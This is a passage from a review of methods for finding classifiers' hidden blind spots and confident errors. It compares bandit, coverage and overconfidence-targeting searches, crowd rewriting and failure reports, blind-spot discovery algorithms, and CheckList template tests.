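A bandit can only beat random checking if some partitions have a higher error rate than others. This requires that the errors form clusters and that the available features separate those clusters from the correct predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that without them no algorithm would do better than a blind search.

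There is decent evidence that these errors cluster. The errors that players found in Beat the Machine followed patterns that a new model could learn, although the players' habits may have exaggerated those patterns. The four-dataset experiment adds less evidence, because in three of the datasets the experimenters created the clusters by deleting subgroups from the training data.

Such clusters can be clearly defined, as they were in Bansal and Weld's reconstruction, though a natural blind spot may not be. For the film sentences, they trained a decision tree and deleted all the training sentences in one of its branches. Those sentences matched on whether they contained each of a few words, which is the kind of pattern that descriptive space partitioning looks for. For the photos, paid workers rated each animal's blackness from 1 to 5, and Bansal and Weld removed the cats rated 5. On a sample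 of 100 photos, the workers agreed almost perfectly about which animals were black.

The Amazon reviews are the most realistic of the four tests, because the experimenters did not delete anything or decide which book reviews the classifier would misread. The complete method still had the lowest regret there, which is the best evidence that it can work on clusters that nobody planted. But the test used only one pair of product categories and a classifier whose only features are which words occur in a review.

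Some clusters are much easier to recognise from features than others. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied online comments that human annotators had already sorted into groups. A program chose comments, learned from the annotations whether each belonged to a given group, and tried to recognise the other members. It used the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, as features. With a few hundred labels, it could recognise comments about women or about Christians with high accuracy. For comments that had drawn the reaction "disagree" or "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comments about an identity share distinctive words, while the reasons for disagreeing with a comment vary much more.

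Those results came from a simple model on top of the features. A small neural network reached 86% accuracy on the "disagree" group with 250 labels, whereas the simple model needed 3,500 to reach 81%. So one method may find a cluster that another misses, even when both use the same features. However, the groups in these tests were already named. Someone searching for unknown errors doesn't know which clusters to test for, so they can't tell whether the chosen features make those clusters hard to find.

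People may be able to supply information that the features lack. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) uses a bandit to choose which decision rules to show workers, who then try to write inputs that contradict those rules.

### When the budget is small

A budget of 20% is generous, since it would cover 200,000 of a million confident predictions. Paying a student intern to read each of them once would cost $15,000 at the 7.5 cents a page in Ipeirotis's example, and a doctor would cost far more. A firm with that much to spend would also learn a good deal from random checks.

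With much smaller budgets, the bandit may never start to learn. UUB begins by drawing one input from every partition. If there are 300 partitions and the oracle can label 100 inputs, the budget runs out a third of the way through this first pass, before any answer has influenced a choice. Even a complete first pass gives little information, because the first query to a partition in which 30% of the inputs are errors will find a correctly labeled input 70% of the time.

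One remedy is to let an answer from one partition change the estimates for others. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) does this for tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It uses 824 recorded trials of an airline booking agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, across 70 scenarios such as a cancellation or a change of flight. Each scenario is an arm, and the agent may fail on one trial of a scenario and succeed on the next. The budget was 50 trials, fewer than the number of arms.

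Their method, Thompson sampling, doesn't have to try every scenario once before it starts choosing. For each scenario, it keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random and multiplies it by an impact score. The scores run from 1 for a simple lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. It then runs the scenario with the highest result. To estimate failure rates for untried scenarios, it fits a model to the trials so far, using features known beforehand, such as whether the task involves a payment.

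With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed search could have found, while an even spread of trials found 25%. The same method without the features reached 82%, helped by the impact scores and the results of its earlier trials, so most of the gain did not depend on the features. They made a reliable difference only with budgets of up to 100 trials. With 700 of the 824 trials, the method found almost everything, and the even spread found 81%.

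Finding failures is easier in this setting than in a pool of photos. An agent can fail the same scenario many times, and each failure counts, so the search can add to its total by rerunning scenarios already known to be bad. A photo can yield only one error. After finding a white dog labelled "cat", the search needs another photo that the classifier gets wrong in the same way, and it can find one only if the features place the two dogs together. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few trials is merely "unexamined", and the same is true of a partition that the bandit has abandoned after a few correct labels.

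## Should a search look for many errors or for different ones?

The bandit search gives all errors equal value, so once it finds a partition full of white chihuahuas, it keeps drawing more of them. This makes sense if the aim is a long list of errors. Bansal and Weld, who wanted to map a classifier's limits, object to counting errors for three reasons.

If a search is scored by the number of errors it finds, a near-copy of a known error adds as much to the score as the first error from a blind spot nobody had noticed. The count also doesn't reflect how well the errors mark out a blind spot. Five misclassified white dogs of different breeds and five misclassified white chihuahuas both score 5, although only the first set shows how far the problem extends. Finally, an error on a bizarre photo counts as much as an error on a common kind of photo, although the classifier will make the second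 error far more often in use.

Their photo experiment shows the first problem. The classifier had seen no black cats in training, and the search looked for cats that it confidently labelled "dog". Most of the first five errors from the best bandit policy were striped tabby cats near a cage, while a search that rewarded variety returned a more diverse set. (The tabbies also suggest a blind spot that the experimenters had not planted.)

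### Credit for coverage

Bansal and Weld replace the count with a coverage utility. It treats each discovered error as an explanation of how the classifier behaves on similar inputs:

utility = sum, over every input x in the pool, of (confidence score of x) × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error)

Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. If the search has found no errors, the utility is 0.

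Take a pool of five inputs, all with a score of 0.9. Three belong to group A and two to group B. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the others in its group and 0 to the other group. Suppose the first error is in A. The next one could be in either group:

| Error found | Calculation | Utility added |
|---|---|---|
| First error, in A | 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) | 2.52 |
| Second error, also in A | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.09 |
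| Second error, in B instead | 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) | 1.71 |

The second error in A adds little because it raises only its own coverage, which the first error had already brought to 0.9. An error in B adds 19 times as much. Group size also matters, since a first error in B would add 1.71 instead of the 2.52 added by a first error in A. Errors in crowded parts of the pool therefore count for more, which answers the third objection.

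The sum includes inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. The first error in A is worth 2.52 even if the classifier was right about the other two, so one odd mistake among many correct predictions can score as well as a real blind spot. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that correct predictions could help show where a blind spot ends, but their utility gives no credit for finding them.

The utility also depends heavily on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bansal and Weld use the formula exp(−distance/σ), so two inputs have a similarity of 0.37 when they are σ apart. If σ is very small, each error covers only itself, and the utility is little more than a count of errors. If σ is very large, the first error covers nearly everything and later ones add almost nothing. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes the same two problems with a similar function, used to pick representative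 prompts for testing language models. The order of selection became largely arbitrary when each prompt covered only a handful of others, and the gains collapsed within the first few dozen selections when each covered too many.

### What a greedy search can guarantee

An error never adds more to a large set of discoveries than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns submodularity:

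gain(x, given Q1) ≤ gain(x, given Q2), whenever Q1 contains everything in Q2

The coverage utility has this property because a new error improves the coverage of an input only if it is closer to that input than every earlier error. This becomes harder as the search finds more errors.

Choosing the best set of errors is intractable, even for someone who already knows where all the errors are. But because the utility is submodular, a greedy search, which always takes the error that adds the most, reaches at least 63% of the best value. Suppose the best B errors have value V. At any stage, adding all of them to the errors found so far would bring the utility to at least V. Because returns diminish, one of them must close at least 1/B of the remaining gap to V, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B choices, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/B)^B times V, which is less than 37%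 of V.

In a real search, no one knows in advance which inputs are errors. Bansal and Weld's version multiplies each input's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage it would add if it were one, then picks the input with the highest product. A query adds nothing if the classifier's label turns out to be correct. This can happen at any step, so the guarantee no longer holds, and an unlucky search could use its whole budget and end with a utility of 0.

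To improve its estimates, the search first sorts the pool into clusters of similar inputs. After each answer, it updates the estimate for every input in the cluster:

new estimate = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries made in the cluster)

Here λ acts as a count of imaginary earlier queries. With a λ of 5 and a starting estimate of 0.1, finding two errors in the first four queries in a cluster raises the estimate to (5 × 0.1 + 2)/(5 + 4), or about 0.28. Bansal and Weld found that starting estimates based on the confidence scores worked better on all four datasets than giving every input the same starting estimate.

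The datasets were their reconstructions of the ones from the bandit experiments. They compared the search with the bandit and with a greedy search that knew every error in advance:

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, objective or subjective | 24% | 63% |
| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
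| Cat and dog photos | 46% | 48% |

The second column averages 60.9%. Bansal and Weld even helped the bandit by having it query the input with the highest expected coverage in its chosen cluster, instead of a random one. But all these figures measure coverage utility, which the bandit was not designed to maximise, so they show that the new search is better at maximising coverage utility, not that it finds more errors.

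The least-confident search is a more demanding baseline. It starts at the confidence threshold and works upwards, and it needs no clusters or utility function. Bansal and Weld report that their search beat it on all four datasets and that the bandit did worse than both.

### Errors that the scores already predict

Maurer and Bennette object that both the count and the coverage utility reward errors that even a perfectly calibrated classifier would make. Checking 100 of such a classifier's predictions scored at 0.65 can turn up about 35 "unknown unknowns", but these show only that the scores were accurate. Users can plan for errors at the predicted rate. The danger comes from errors above that rate, so Maurer and Bennette propose searching for overconfidence instead.

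The objection is convincing for a classifier whose scores are accurate on every kind of input. But scores can be right on average and badly wrong in one region, as with the white dogs, and this also happens in newer models. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) studied 48 pairings of a language model with a dataset, using a method that groups inputs whose scores are off in the same direction. In 18 pairings, the calibration error of the worst region was at least 6 percentage points higher than that of the whole dataset, and these regions held 41% of the test inputs on average. So a search that finds errors at the predicted rate overall may still have found a blind spot, and comparing found with predicted errors is most useful one region at a time. However, the study used data that already had correct labels, and someone with a small query budget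 would have far fewer labels for this comparison.

### Two opposite results

Maurer and Bennette's other objection is that the coverage search loses on its own measure. In their tests, querying the least confident inputs gave higher coverage utility on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld report. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
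|---|---|---|
| Inputs searched | Confident predictions from one test set of 5,000 per dataset | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs per dataset |
| Queries | Up to 50 in the published photo curves | 100 |
| Text classifiers | Logistic regression on single words | The same |
| Photo classifier | Neural network with 5 layers | Neural network with 10 layers |
| Higher coverage utility | Coverage search | Least-confident search |

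The least-confident search is a strong rival. If the scores are roughly right, a query at 0.65 finds an error 35% of the time and a query at 0.95 only 5% of the time. Maurer and Bennette confirm that this search found more errors. The errors may also be varied without any effort, because inputs with similar scores can differ greatly in every other respect. The coverage utility hardly penalises errors with low scores, since it weights each error by the scores of the inputs around it, so an error at 0.66 surrounded by inputs at 0.95 is worth more than an error at 0.95 surrounded by inputs at 0.66.

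None of this explains why the two teams got opposite results. They used different photo classifiers, but that can't account for the results on the three text datasets. Luck is more likely to have affected Bansal and Weld's results, which came from single test sets, than results from 1,000 repeated samples, though it would have had to favour the same search four times. The larger budget may also have helped the least-confident search, because a long list of errors eventually covers most of the pool.

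Two details in the papers suggest that the teams may not have run the same search. The selection rule that Maurer and Bennette print for the coverage search leaves out the sum over all inputs. If their program left it out too, it mostly ignored the neighbours that the coverage utility is meant to count. An earlier version of their paper also names different critical classes: cats instead of dogs for the photos, and negative instead of positive for both sets of reviews. This may be loose wording, since they used Bansal and Weld's published data, but searching photos labelled "cat" targets different errors from searching photos labelled "dog".

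Later evidence makes the conflict less surprising. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing inputs to check, on 17 classifiers of computer code. Choosing inputs by uncertainty was effective at finding failures early, but the results varied substantially with the task and the model. A coverage search may therefore not beat the least-confident search on a new classifier, even when coverage is the aim.

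### Searching for overconfidence

Maurer and Bennette took their own utility from the facility-location problem, in which a firm wants to open profitable sites that are close to its customers. Discovered errors take the place of the sites, and the inputs in the pool take the place of the customers:

utility = sum, over discovered errors, of log(1/(1 − c)) − average distance from an input to its nearest discovered error

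Here c is the confidence score of the error. The reward for one error is 1.05 at a score of 0.65, 2.30 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99. The reward is based on the expected number of queries needed to find an error. If a score of 0.9 is accurate, the classifier is wrong on one in ten inputs with that score, so a search needs ten queries on average to find an error. At 0.99 it needs 100. The logarithm keeps the search from using its limited queries on extremely rare errors.

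The reward only partly answers their first objection. If the scores are accurate, the average reward for a query is (1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c)), which is 0.37 at a score of 0.65 and 0.23 at 0.9. On a calibrated classifier, the reward therefore steers the search to the lowest scores allowed, where it finds just the kind of errors that the scores predict. High scores are a better choice only if the classifier is overconfident there. At 0.9, for example, the true error rate would have to be above about 16%, rather than the 10% that the score implies.

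This utility also discourages near-copies less strongly than the coverage utility does. In the five-input example, a second error in A would score the same 2.30 as the first, and only the distance term would favour an error in B.

The search is again greedy, but it estimates the chance of an error with a logistic regression fitted to the oracle's answers so far. An answer about one input can therefore change the estimate for every other input, not just those in the same cluster. The search uses 1 − c as its estimate until the oracle has found at least one error and one correct label.

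To compare searches with different utilities, Maurer and Bennette needed a neutral measure. They adapted one from medical statistics, where researchers compare the deaths in a group of patients with the number that the patients' initial risks predict. The standardized discovery ratio is

errors found / sum, over all queried inputs, of (1 − c)

If a search queries 100 inputs with scores of 0.9, the scores predict 10 errors. If it finds 16, the ratio of found to predicted errors is 1.6. If the scores were accurate, only about 4% of random samples would contain 16 or more errors, so this result would be fair evidence of overconfidence. The ratio is much less reliable at very high scores. For 100 inputs scored at 0.99, the scores predict one error, but even if they were accurate, about a quarter of random samples would contain two or more, giving a ratio of at least 2.

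The results depended on where each classifier was overconfident:

| Dataset | Most overconfident scores | Higher facility-location utility | Discovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of film sentences | Just above 0.65 | Least-confident search | Similar for all four searches |
| Amazon reviews | Around 0.9 | Facility-location search, but inconsistently | Facility-location search typically highest |
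| Cat and dog photos | Several ranges, mostly high | Usually facility-location search | Facility-location search typically highest |

On the photos, the facility-location search had a median ratio 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and least-confident searches. The coverage search's median was therefore about a third higher than that of the simple least-confident search, so the coverage search was sometimes better even in Maurer and Bennette's own tests.

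Maurer and Bennette reasonably regard their losses on the film sentences as appropriate, because the worst overconfidence there was near the threshold, where the least-confident search begins. By the same reasoning, the coverage search's losses on those two datasets are weak evidence against it. The advantage of the facility-location search is that its discovery ratio was at least as good as the others' on every dataset, which matters because nobody knows beforehand where a new classifier will be overconfident. But 16 near-identical errors count the same as 16 different ones in this ratio, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search found more kinds of error.

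### Counting kinds of error

Later researchers have measured variety directly by clustering the errors and counting the clusters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, did this for 15 ways of choosing inputs, with budgets of 50 to 200 queries. Their models were small (under 20 million parameters).

On film reviews, with a simple linear classifier, the method that found the most errors picks inputs that are surprising compared with the training data. It found an average of 123 errors in about 125 queries, a high rate for a classifier with 87% accuracy, but they fell into only two clusters. Another method, which combines uncertain inputs of a familiar kind with random inputs of an unfamiliar kind, found 34.5 errors in 7.5 clusters. Finding many errors does not always conflict with finding different ones. On corrupted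 images of handwritten digits, the first method found both the most errors, 115, and the most clusters, 14.5.

Two of the methods chose inputs only for how much they differed from one another. Across all the tests, they found just under four clusters on average, about the same as random checking. When a classifier is right most of the time, it classifies most of the inputs in a varied set correctly. This result supports the part of Bansal and Weld's design that multiplies the coverage an input would add by its chance of being an error.

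Some searches for errors in large language models still aim to find as many as possible. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) presents a search for factual errors that retrieves questions similar to those the model has already got wrong. It found 26.7% more errors than one earlier method and about 40 times as many as another, at a lower cost per error.

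*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewards both number and variety by counting errors of each kind only up to a cap. With a cap of 10, thirty errors of one kind are worth 10, and ten errors of each of three kinds are worth 30. The search pursues this goal indirectly, using a bandit rule to divide its budget between questions on new topics and variations on questions the model got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, existing benchmarks produced about 240 clustered errors in 4 clusters, while the new search produced about the same number in 19. Part of the increase in clusters may come from the method, because writing several variations on one question tends to create a compact cluster.

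In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues tested a search for varied failures on more recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their program writes requests to chatbots and in-car assistants and gives extra credit to requests unlike those that have already caused a failure. A language model judges the replies instead of a human oracle, and the search does not use confidence scores. Over more than a million tests, the search with extra credit found fewer failures than the same search without it, but it covered more kinds of failure in all five systems tested.

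To make that comparison fair, Sorokin and colleagues drew samples of equal size from each search's failures before counting the kinds. Their result shows that, for example, 50 failures from the varied search cover more kinds than 50 from the ordinary one, but not that the varied search found more kinds in total. Suppose the ordinary search finds 300 failures, 10% of them of unusual kinds, and the varied search finds 100, 25% of them of unusual kinds. The ordinary search has then found 30 unusual failures and the varied search 25. The varied search is better for a developer with time to study only 50 failures, but a developer who can sort through all of them may learn as much from the search that finds more.

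## What can people contribute beyond a correct label?

In the bandit and coverage searches, a person only labels the inputs the algorithm picks. But someone who has read a review or looked at a photo can also alter it so that the classifier gets it wrong, or describe the kind of input the classifier gets wrong so that a developer can look for more like it.

### Rewriting an input

In "Contradict the Machine", Vandenhof and Law ask workers to alter text. The method first approximates the classifier with short rules. A program learns which combinations of words separate the inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class from all the others. If the critical class is "positive film review", one rule might be

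contains "best" and does not contain "bad" → positive

A worker then sees a rule and a review that fits it, which the classifier has confidently labelled positive. If the review is negative, the worker reports an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to make it negative without breaking the rule. For example, "The best film of the year" could become "The best part of this film was the closing credits". The new sentence still contains "best" and lacks "bad", so if the rule describes the classifier correctly, the classifier will label it positive. A worker who can't think of a suitable change rejects the input.

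Each error found is worth 1, minus a fixed amount for the action the worker took, out of three possible actions. The program picks the rule by Thompson sampling, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury later used to test an airline agent. For each rule, it estimates how often the inputs are already errors, how often a rewritten input is misclassified, and how often workers give up.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk with classifiers that only count words. They created blind spots by removing a cluster of similar texts from the training data, and compared the total utility with that of the bandit search:

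| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Did seeing the rule help workers? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | 67.5% | No |
| 500,000 food reviews | 32.1% | Yes, greatly |
| 5,000 text messages (spam or not) | 68.5% | Yes, greatly |

The precision of the film-review rules, meaning the share of matching reviews that the classifier confidently labelled as positive, was only 60.7%. A worker could therefore follow a rule and still not fool the classifier. Yet the gain over the bandit was almost as large for the film reviews as for the text messages. Most of that gain probably came from letting workers rewrite reviews, with or without a rule.

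Thompson sampling did not do much better than picking rules at random. One likely reason is that rewriting makes the rules more similar in how often they lead to errors. Suppose 10% of the inputs under one rule are already errors and none are under another, and workers can turn 60% of the correctly classified inputs into errors by rewriting them. A query then finds an error 64% of the time under the first rule and 60% under the second. If workers only labeled inputs, the figures would be 10% and 0%, so the choice of rule would matter far more.

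The gains over the bandit need careful interpretation because this method, unlike the bandit, also gets credit for errors on sentences that workers wrote themselves, and real reviewers may seldom write such sentences. The gains also depend on how much effort each rewrite is counted as, since rewriting takes longer than labelling. A rule about two or three words approximates a classifier that counts words much better than it approximates a language model that takes word order into account, so low precision may well be normal for newer classifiers.

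### What the classifier used and what it should have used

Photos are harder to rewrite, but people can say what matters in them. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a system around this idea for classifiers that recognise indoor scenes. Their example is a kitchen photo that a classifier confidently labelled "conference room".

Some workers specify what the classifier should learn. A program first lists the objects in the photo and the relations between them, such as "oven in room". It names objects correctly only about a third of the time, so the workers correct the list. They then rate each item's relevance and choose the smallest set sufficient to identify the scene. For the kitchen, the relevant objects include the microwave, oven, counter and sink.

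Other workers describe what the classifier has learned. A second program highlights the pixels that most influenced the label, and the workers draw boxes around the highlighted objects and name them. In the kitchen photo, the highlighted objects were a chair and the ceiling.

The difference between the two lists briefly describes the error. "Kitchen, minus oven, conference room" means that the classifier mistakes kitchens for conference rooms because it ignores ovens. "Conference room, plus sofa, living room" means that it mistakes a conference room for a living room because of a sofa.

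The system then uses the descriptions to find more errors. It groups similar photos beforehand and has workers describe one representative photo from each group. If that photo is a high-confidence error, the system flags the other high-scoring photos in its group.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested this on two photo collections with 300 described photos each. They gave the classifiers nine known biases, for example by training them on kitchens without ovens. The results for one classifier imply that the system found about 930 of the 1,543 errors caused by these biases in the first collection and about 675 of 1,596 in the second.

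They also compared the system with the bandit and four simpler searches, using two classifiers, both collections and two types of error. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged photos that are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the search flags). The system had the highest F1 score in all eight comparisons, on average 31% above the bandit's, though another search sometimes had higher precision or recall.

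Results varied widely between biases. On the first collection, the system found all 98 errors caused by ignoring sofas in living rooms, with no false alarms. For conference rooms where the missing clue was "woman at table", it found only a quarter of the 16 errors, with more than ten false alarms for each.

Human work improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% compared with a fully automatic version. Most of the improvement came from descriptions of what the classifier had used. Adding descriptions of what it should have learned improved each measure by only about 5%, although it helped precision more when the budget was small. These scores measure only how many errors the system finds, not whether it shows a developer that ovens are the problem, which may be more useful.

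*XCrowd* (Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux, 2024) applied the same comparison to text, using classifiers that label how two names in a sentence are related. Given "The twins, Fred and George, are Percy's younger brothers", for instance, a classifier should label Fred and George as siblings. Workers highlighted the words that justified the answer, and a program estimated which words the classifier had relied on. For one older classifier, the overlap between the two sets of words had an average F1 score of 0.92 when the classifier was right and 0.45 when it was wrong.

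This difference is weaker evidence than it looks that wrong answers come from wrong reasons, because part of it has a simpler explanation. Smirnova and colleagues also tried a crude substitute for the program's estimate: every word between the two names. The substitute uses no information about how the classifier works, yet its overlap with the workers' highlights also fell when the classifier was wrong. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three classifiers, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59, while the overlap for the program's estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.44. Some of the errors therefore occur because the sentence has many irrelevant words between the names.

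The highlights also had limited use in predicting errors on new sentences, which no worker had highlighted. Smirnova and colleagues trained an error predictor with and without information about how the classifier's reasons compared with the words workers had highlighted in earlier sentences. This information raised the predictor's F1 score from 0.40 to 0.47 for the older classifier, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 for RoBERTa. Another method caught 83% to 98% of the errors, but at least 73% of its warnings were false alarms.

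### Reports from users

Software companies have long relied on users to report bugs. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same for classifiers. A failure report is a sentence from a user explaining how or why the system went wrong. One bug report can be enough for a programmer to find and fix the faulty code, but developers need many failure reports to see a pattern, because any one of them may describe a one-off mistake.

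Cabrera and colleagues asked people to explain the errors of a classifier that detects, with more than 99% accuracy, whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 for every three misclassified photos to suggest the likely reason for each error, and collected 163 reports. Ten people with machine learning experience then explored the reports with Deblinder, a tool that maps their key phrases and places related ones close together. Seven of the ten concluded that the classifier failed on thin, clear or rimless frames, five named dark lenses and four named covered eyes.

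The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten read the same reports. Cabrera and colleagues warn that such reports can mislead in two ways. The reports cover only errors, so the classifier may be right about most people with clear frames even if many reports mention them. The workers may also have guessed the wrong cause. For example, everyone with clear frames in those photos may have worn them low on the nose, and the position of the glasses may have caused the errors.

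Deblinder lets a developer test each possibility. The developer can run the classifier on new photos of people in clear frames, or darken the frames in an old photo and see whether the label changes. Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the classifier with 673 extra photos, mostly of people with clear glasses or covered faces. These photos improved the classifier more than 644 ordinary ones did at almost every training set size, which is some evidence that the descriptions identified real weaknesses.

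In this experiment, the workers explained errors that the developers had already found. Once a system is in use, its users could also find errors, if they can see its output and tell when it is wrong. For example, a traveller could tell if a system was wrong about whether they were wearing glasses, but few people could spot a mistake in the analysis of financial data.

A description can also guide a search for more errors. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020), workers find errors as in Beat the Machine and label the pattern behind them. A program then trains an "expansion classifier" on these labels to find similar inputs in an unlabelled collection. If the pattern is "white dogs", for example, the expansion classifier looks for more white dogs. The original classifier may have labelled some of these inputs correctly, so they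 are only candidate errors. Cabrera and colleagues point out that the method needs a program that can recognise the pattern, which is often hard to build.

People can even describe what is likely to cause errors before anyone has tested a classifier. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had people annotate 10,000 photos with what makes each one unusual for its class. The annotators could compare each photo with similar ones from other classes, because it is hard to tell from one photo what is rare in a collection. They identified 20 kinds of oddity, including hidden objects, poor lighting and strange camera angles. Unusual content was the largest category. Commercial image classifiers had serious difficulty with these photos. A tester can start from such a list, but still has to test a particular classifier to find out which oddities it handles badly.

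### Are the descriptions right?

Several algorithms try to sort a classifier's errors into groups that people can describe. They need a collection that already has correct labels, so they help people understand errors rather than find them on a small query budget. Researchers often judged these algorithms by whether the photos in a group seemed to have something in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether people's descriptions of the groups were true.

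The study used a classifier that detected objects in everyday photos, and covered five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. It counted a photo as an error if the classifier missed the object, whatever the classifier's confidence score. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 photos. Some sets came from one of two grouping algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of errors. For each set, the student described a kind of photo on which the classifier did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photos that fitted the description.

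Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 photos that matched each description, whether or not the classifier had got them wrong. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they could not find even 15 matching photos. The results for the other 136 are in the last column:

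| Source of the photos | Average number that fitted the description (out of 20) | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Grouping the errors can therefore help, but even with the better algorithm, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

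Descriptions that fitted most of the photos were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos from an algorithm, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give an example of how this can happen in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may gather the other 10% into one group. Every photo in the group fits the description "zebras with people", so a user may wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on all such photos.

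People also interpret the same evidence differently. Three students saw each of the algorithms' groups, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A team could treat the different descriptions as competing hypotheses and test each, but a developer working alone might think of only one.

Testing a description requires a new sample of inputs that fit it, chosen without regard to whether the classifier got them right. The sample should not be too small. If the classifier detects an object 70% of the time and the described group is no harder than the rest, the detection rate in a sample of 15 photos will still be more than 20 points lower about 5% of the time. With 40 photos, this happens well under 1% of the time. Several of the students similarly asked to see how the classifier did on more photos before settling on a description.

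To find out how many blind spots such algorithms miss, Plumb and colleagues planted some, as the organisers of the contest with four secret faults did. They trained classifiers to detect squares in simple computer-drawn images, and created each blind spot by mislabelling every training image of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. Each classifier had one to three blind spots. It was almost always wrong on images in them and 99% accurate on the rest, so there were no other blind spots to find.

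An algorithm could return up to ten groups of images. It got credit for a blind spot if its groups covered at least 80% of it, counting only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot. In a second experiment with real photos, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50%:

| Algorithm | Planted blind spots found, drawn images | Planted blind spots found, real photos |
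|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even by the easier standard, the best algorithm missed about half of the blind spots in real photos. All four algorithms did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. With real photos, they also had more trouble with specific blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than with broad ones, such as "zebras". Real classifiers may have many specific blind spots, and a developer who doesn't know what they are can't adjust an algorithm's settings to suit them. These blind spots were also planted, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well the algorithms would find natural ones.

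The two studies also rank the algorithms differently. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, found more of the planted blind spots than Domino did, but the students wrote more correct descriptions from Domino's groups. The difference in descriptions could be due to chance. Still, an algorithm can recover most of a blind spot's images without helping anyone describe it correctly, so a developer who needs a description has reason to prefer tests with people.

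## What do tests written from templates reveal?

To check a claim such as "the classifier fails on clear glasses", a tester needs new photos, which can be hard to find. New text is easier to produce, because a tester can write one sentence with gaps and have a program fill them in hundreds of ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool built around such templates. The approach comes from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at its code. Template tests therefore work even on a service bought from another company. They are a form of open-ended search, since people write the inputs.

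The tester starts with a grid. Its rows are capabilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten and expect testers to add their own. The columns are three types of test. These examples are for a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral:

| Test type | Capability | Example | The classifier fails if |
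|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I didn't love the food." | The label isn't "negative" |
| Invariance | Names | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a message to an airline | The label changes, and the probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Vocabulary | Add "You are lame." to a message | The sentiment becomes more positive by more than 0.1 |

### From one sentence to a thousand

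The first example comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The program fills it with every combination of the listed words. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Lists of 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things give 1,000, and each further thing adds 50.

The tester decides only once that all these sentences are negative. This saves a great deal of labelling, but one bad entry can spoil many cases. To help fill the lists, CheckList includes a language model that suggests words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", its suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them by sentiment. If "regret" slipped into the list of ten positive verbs, 100 of the 1,000 sentences would have the wrong label. (Later tools, such as AdaTest, leave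 more of the writing to a language model.)

### Finding errors without true labels

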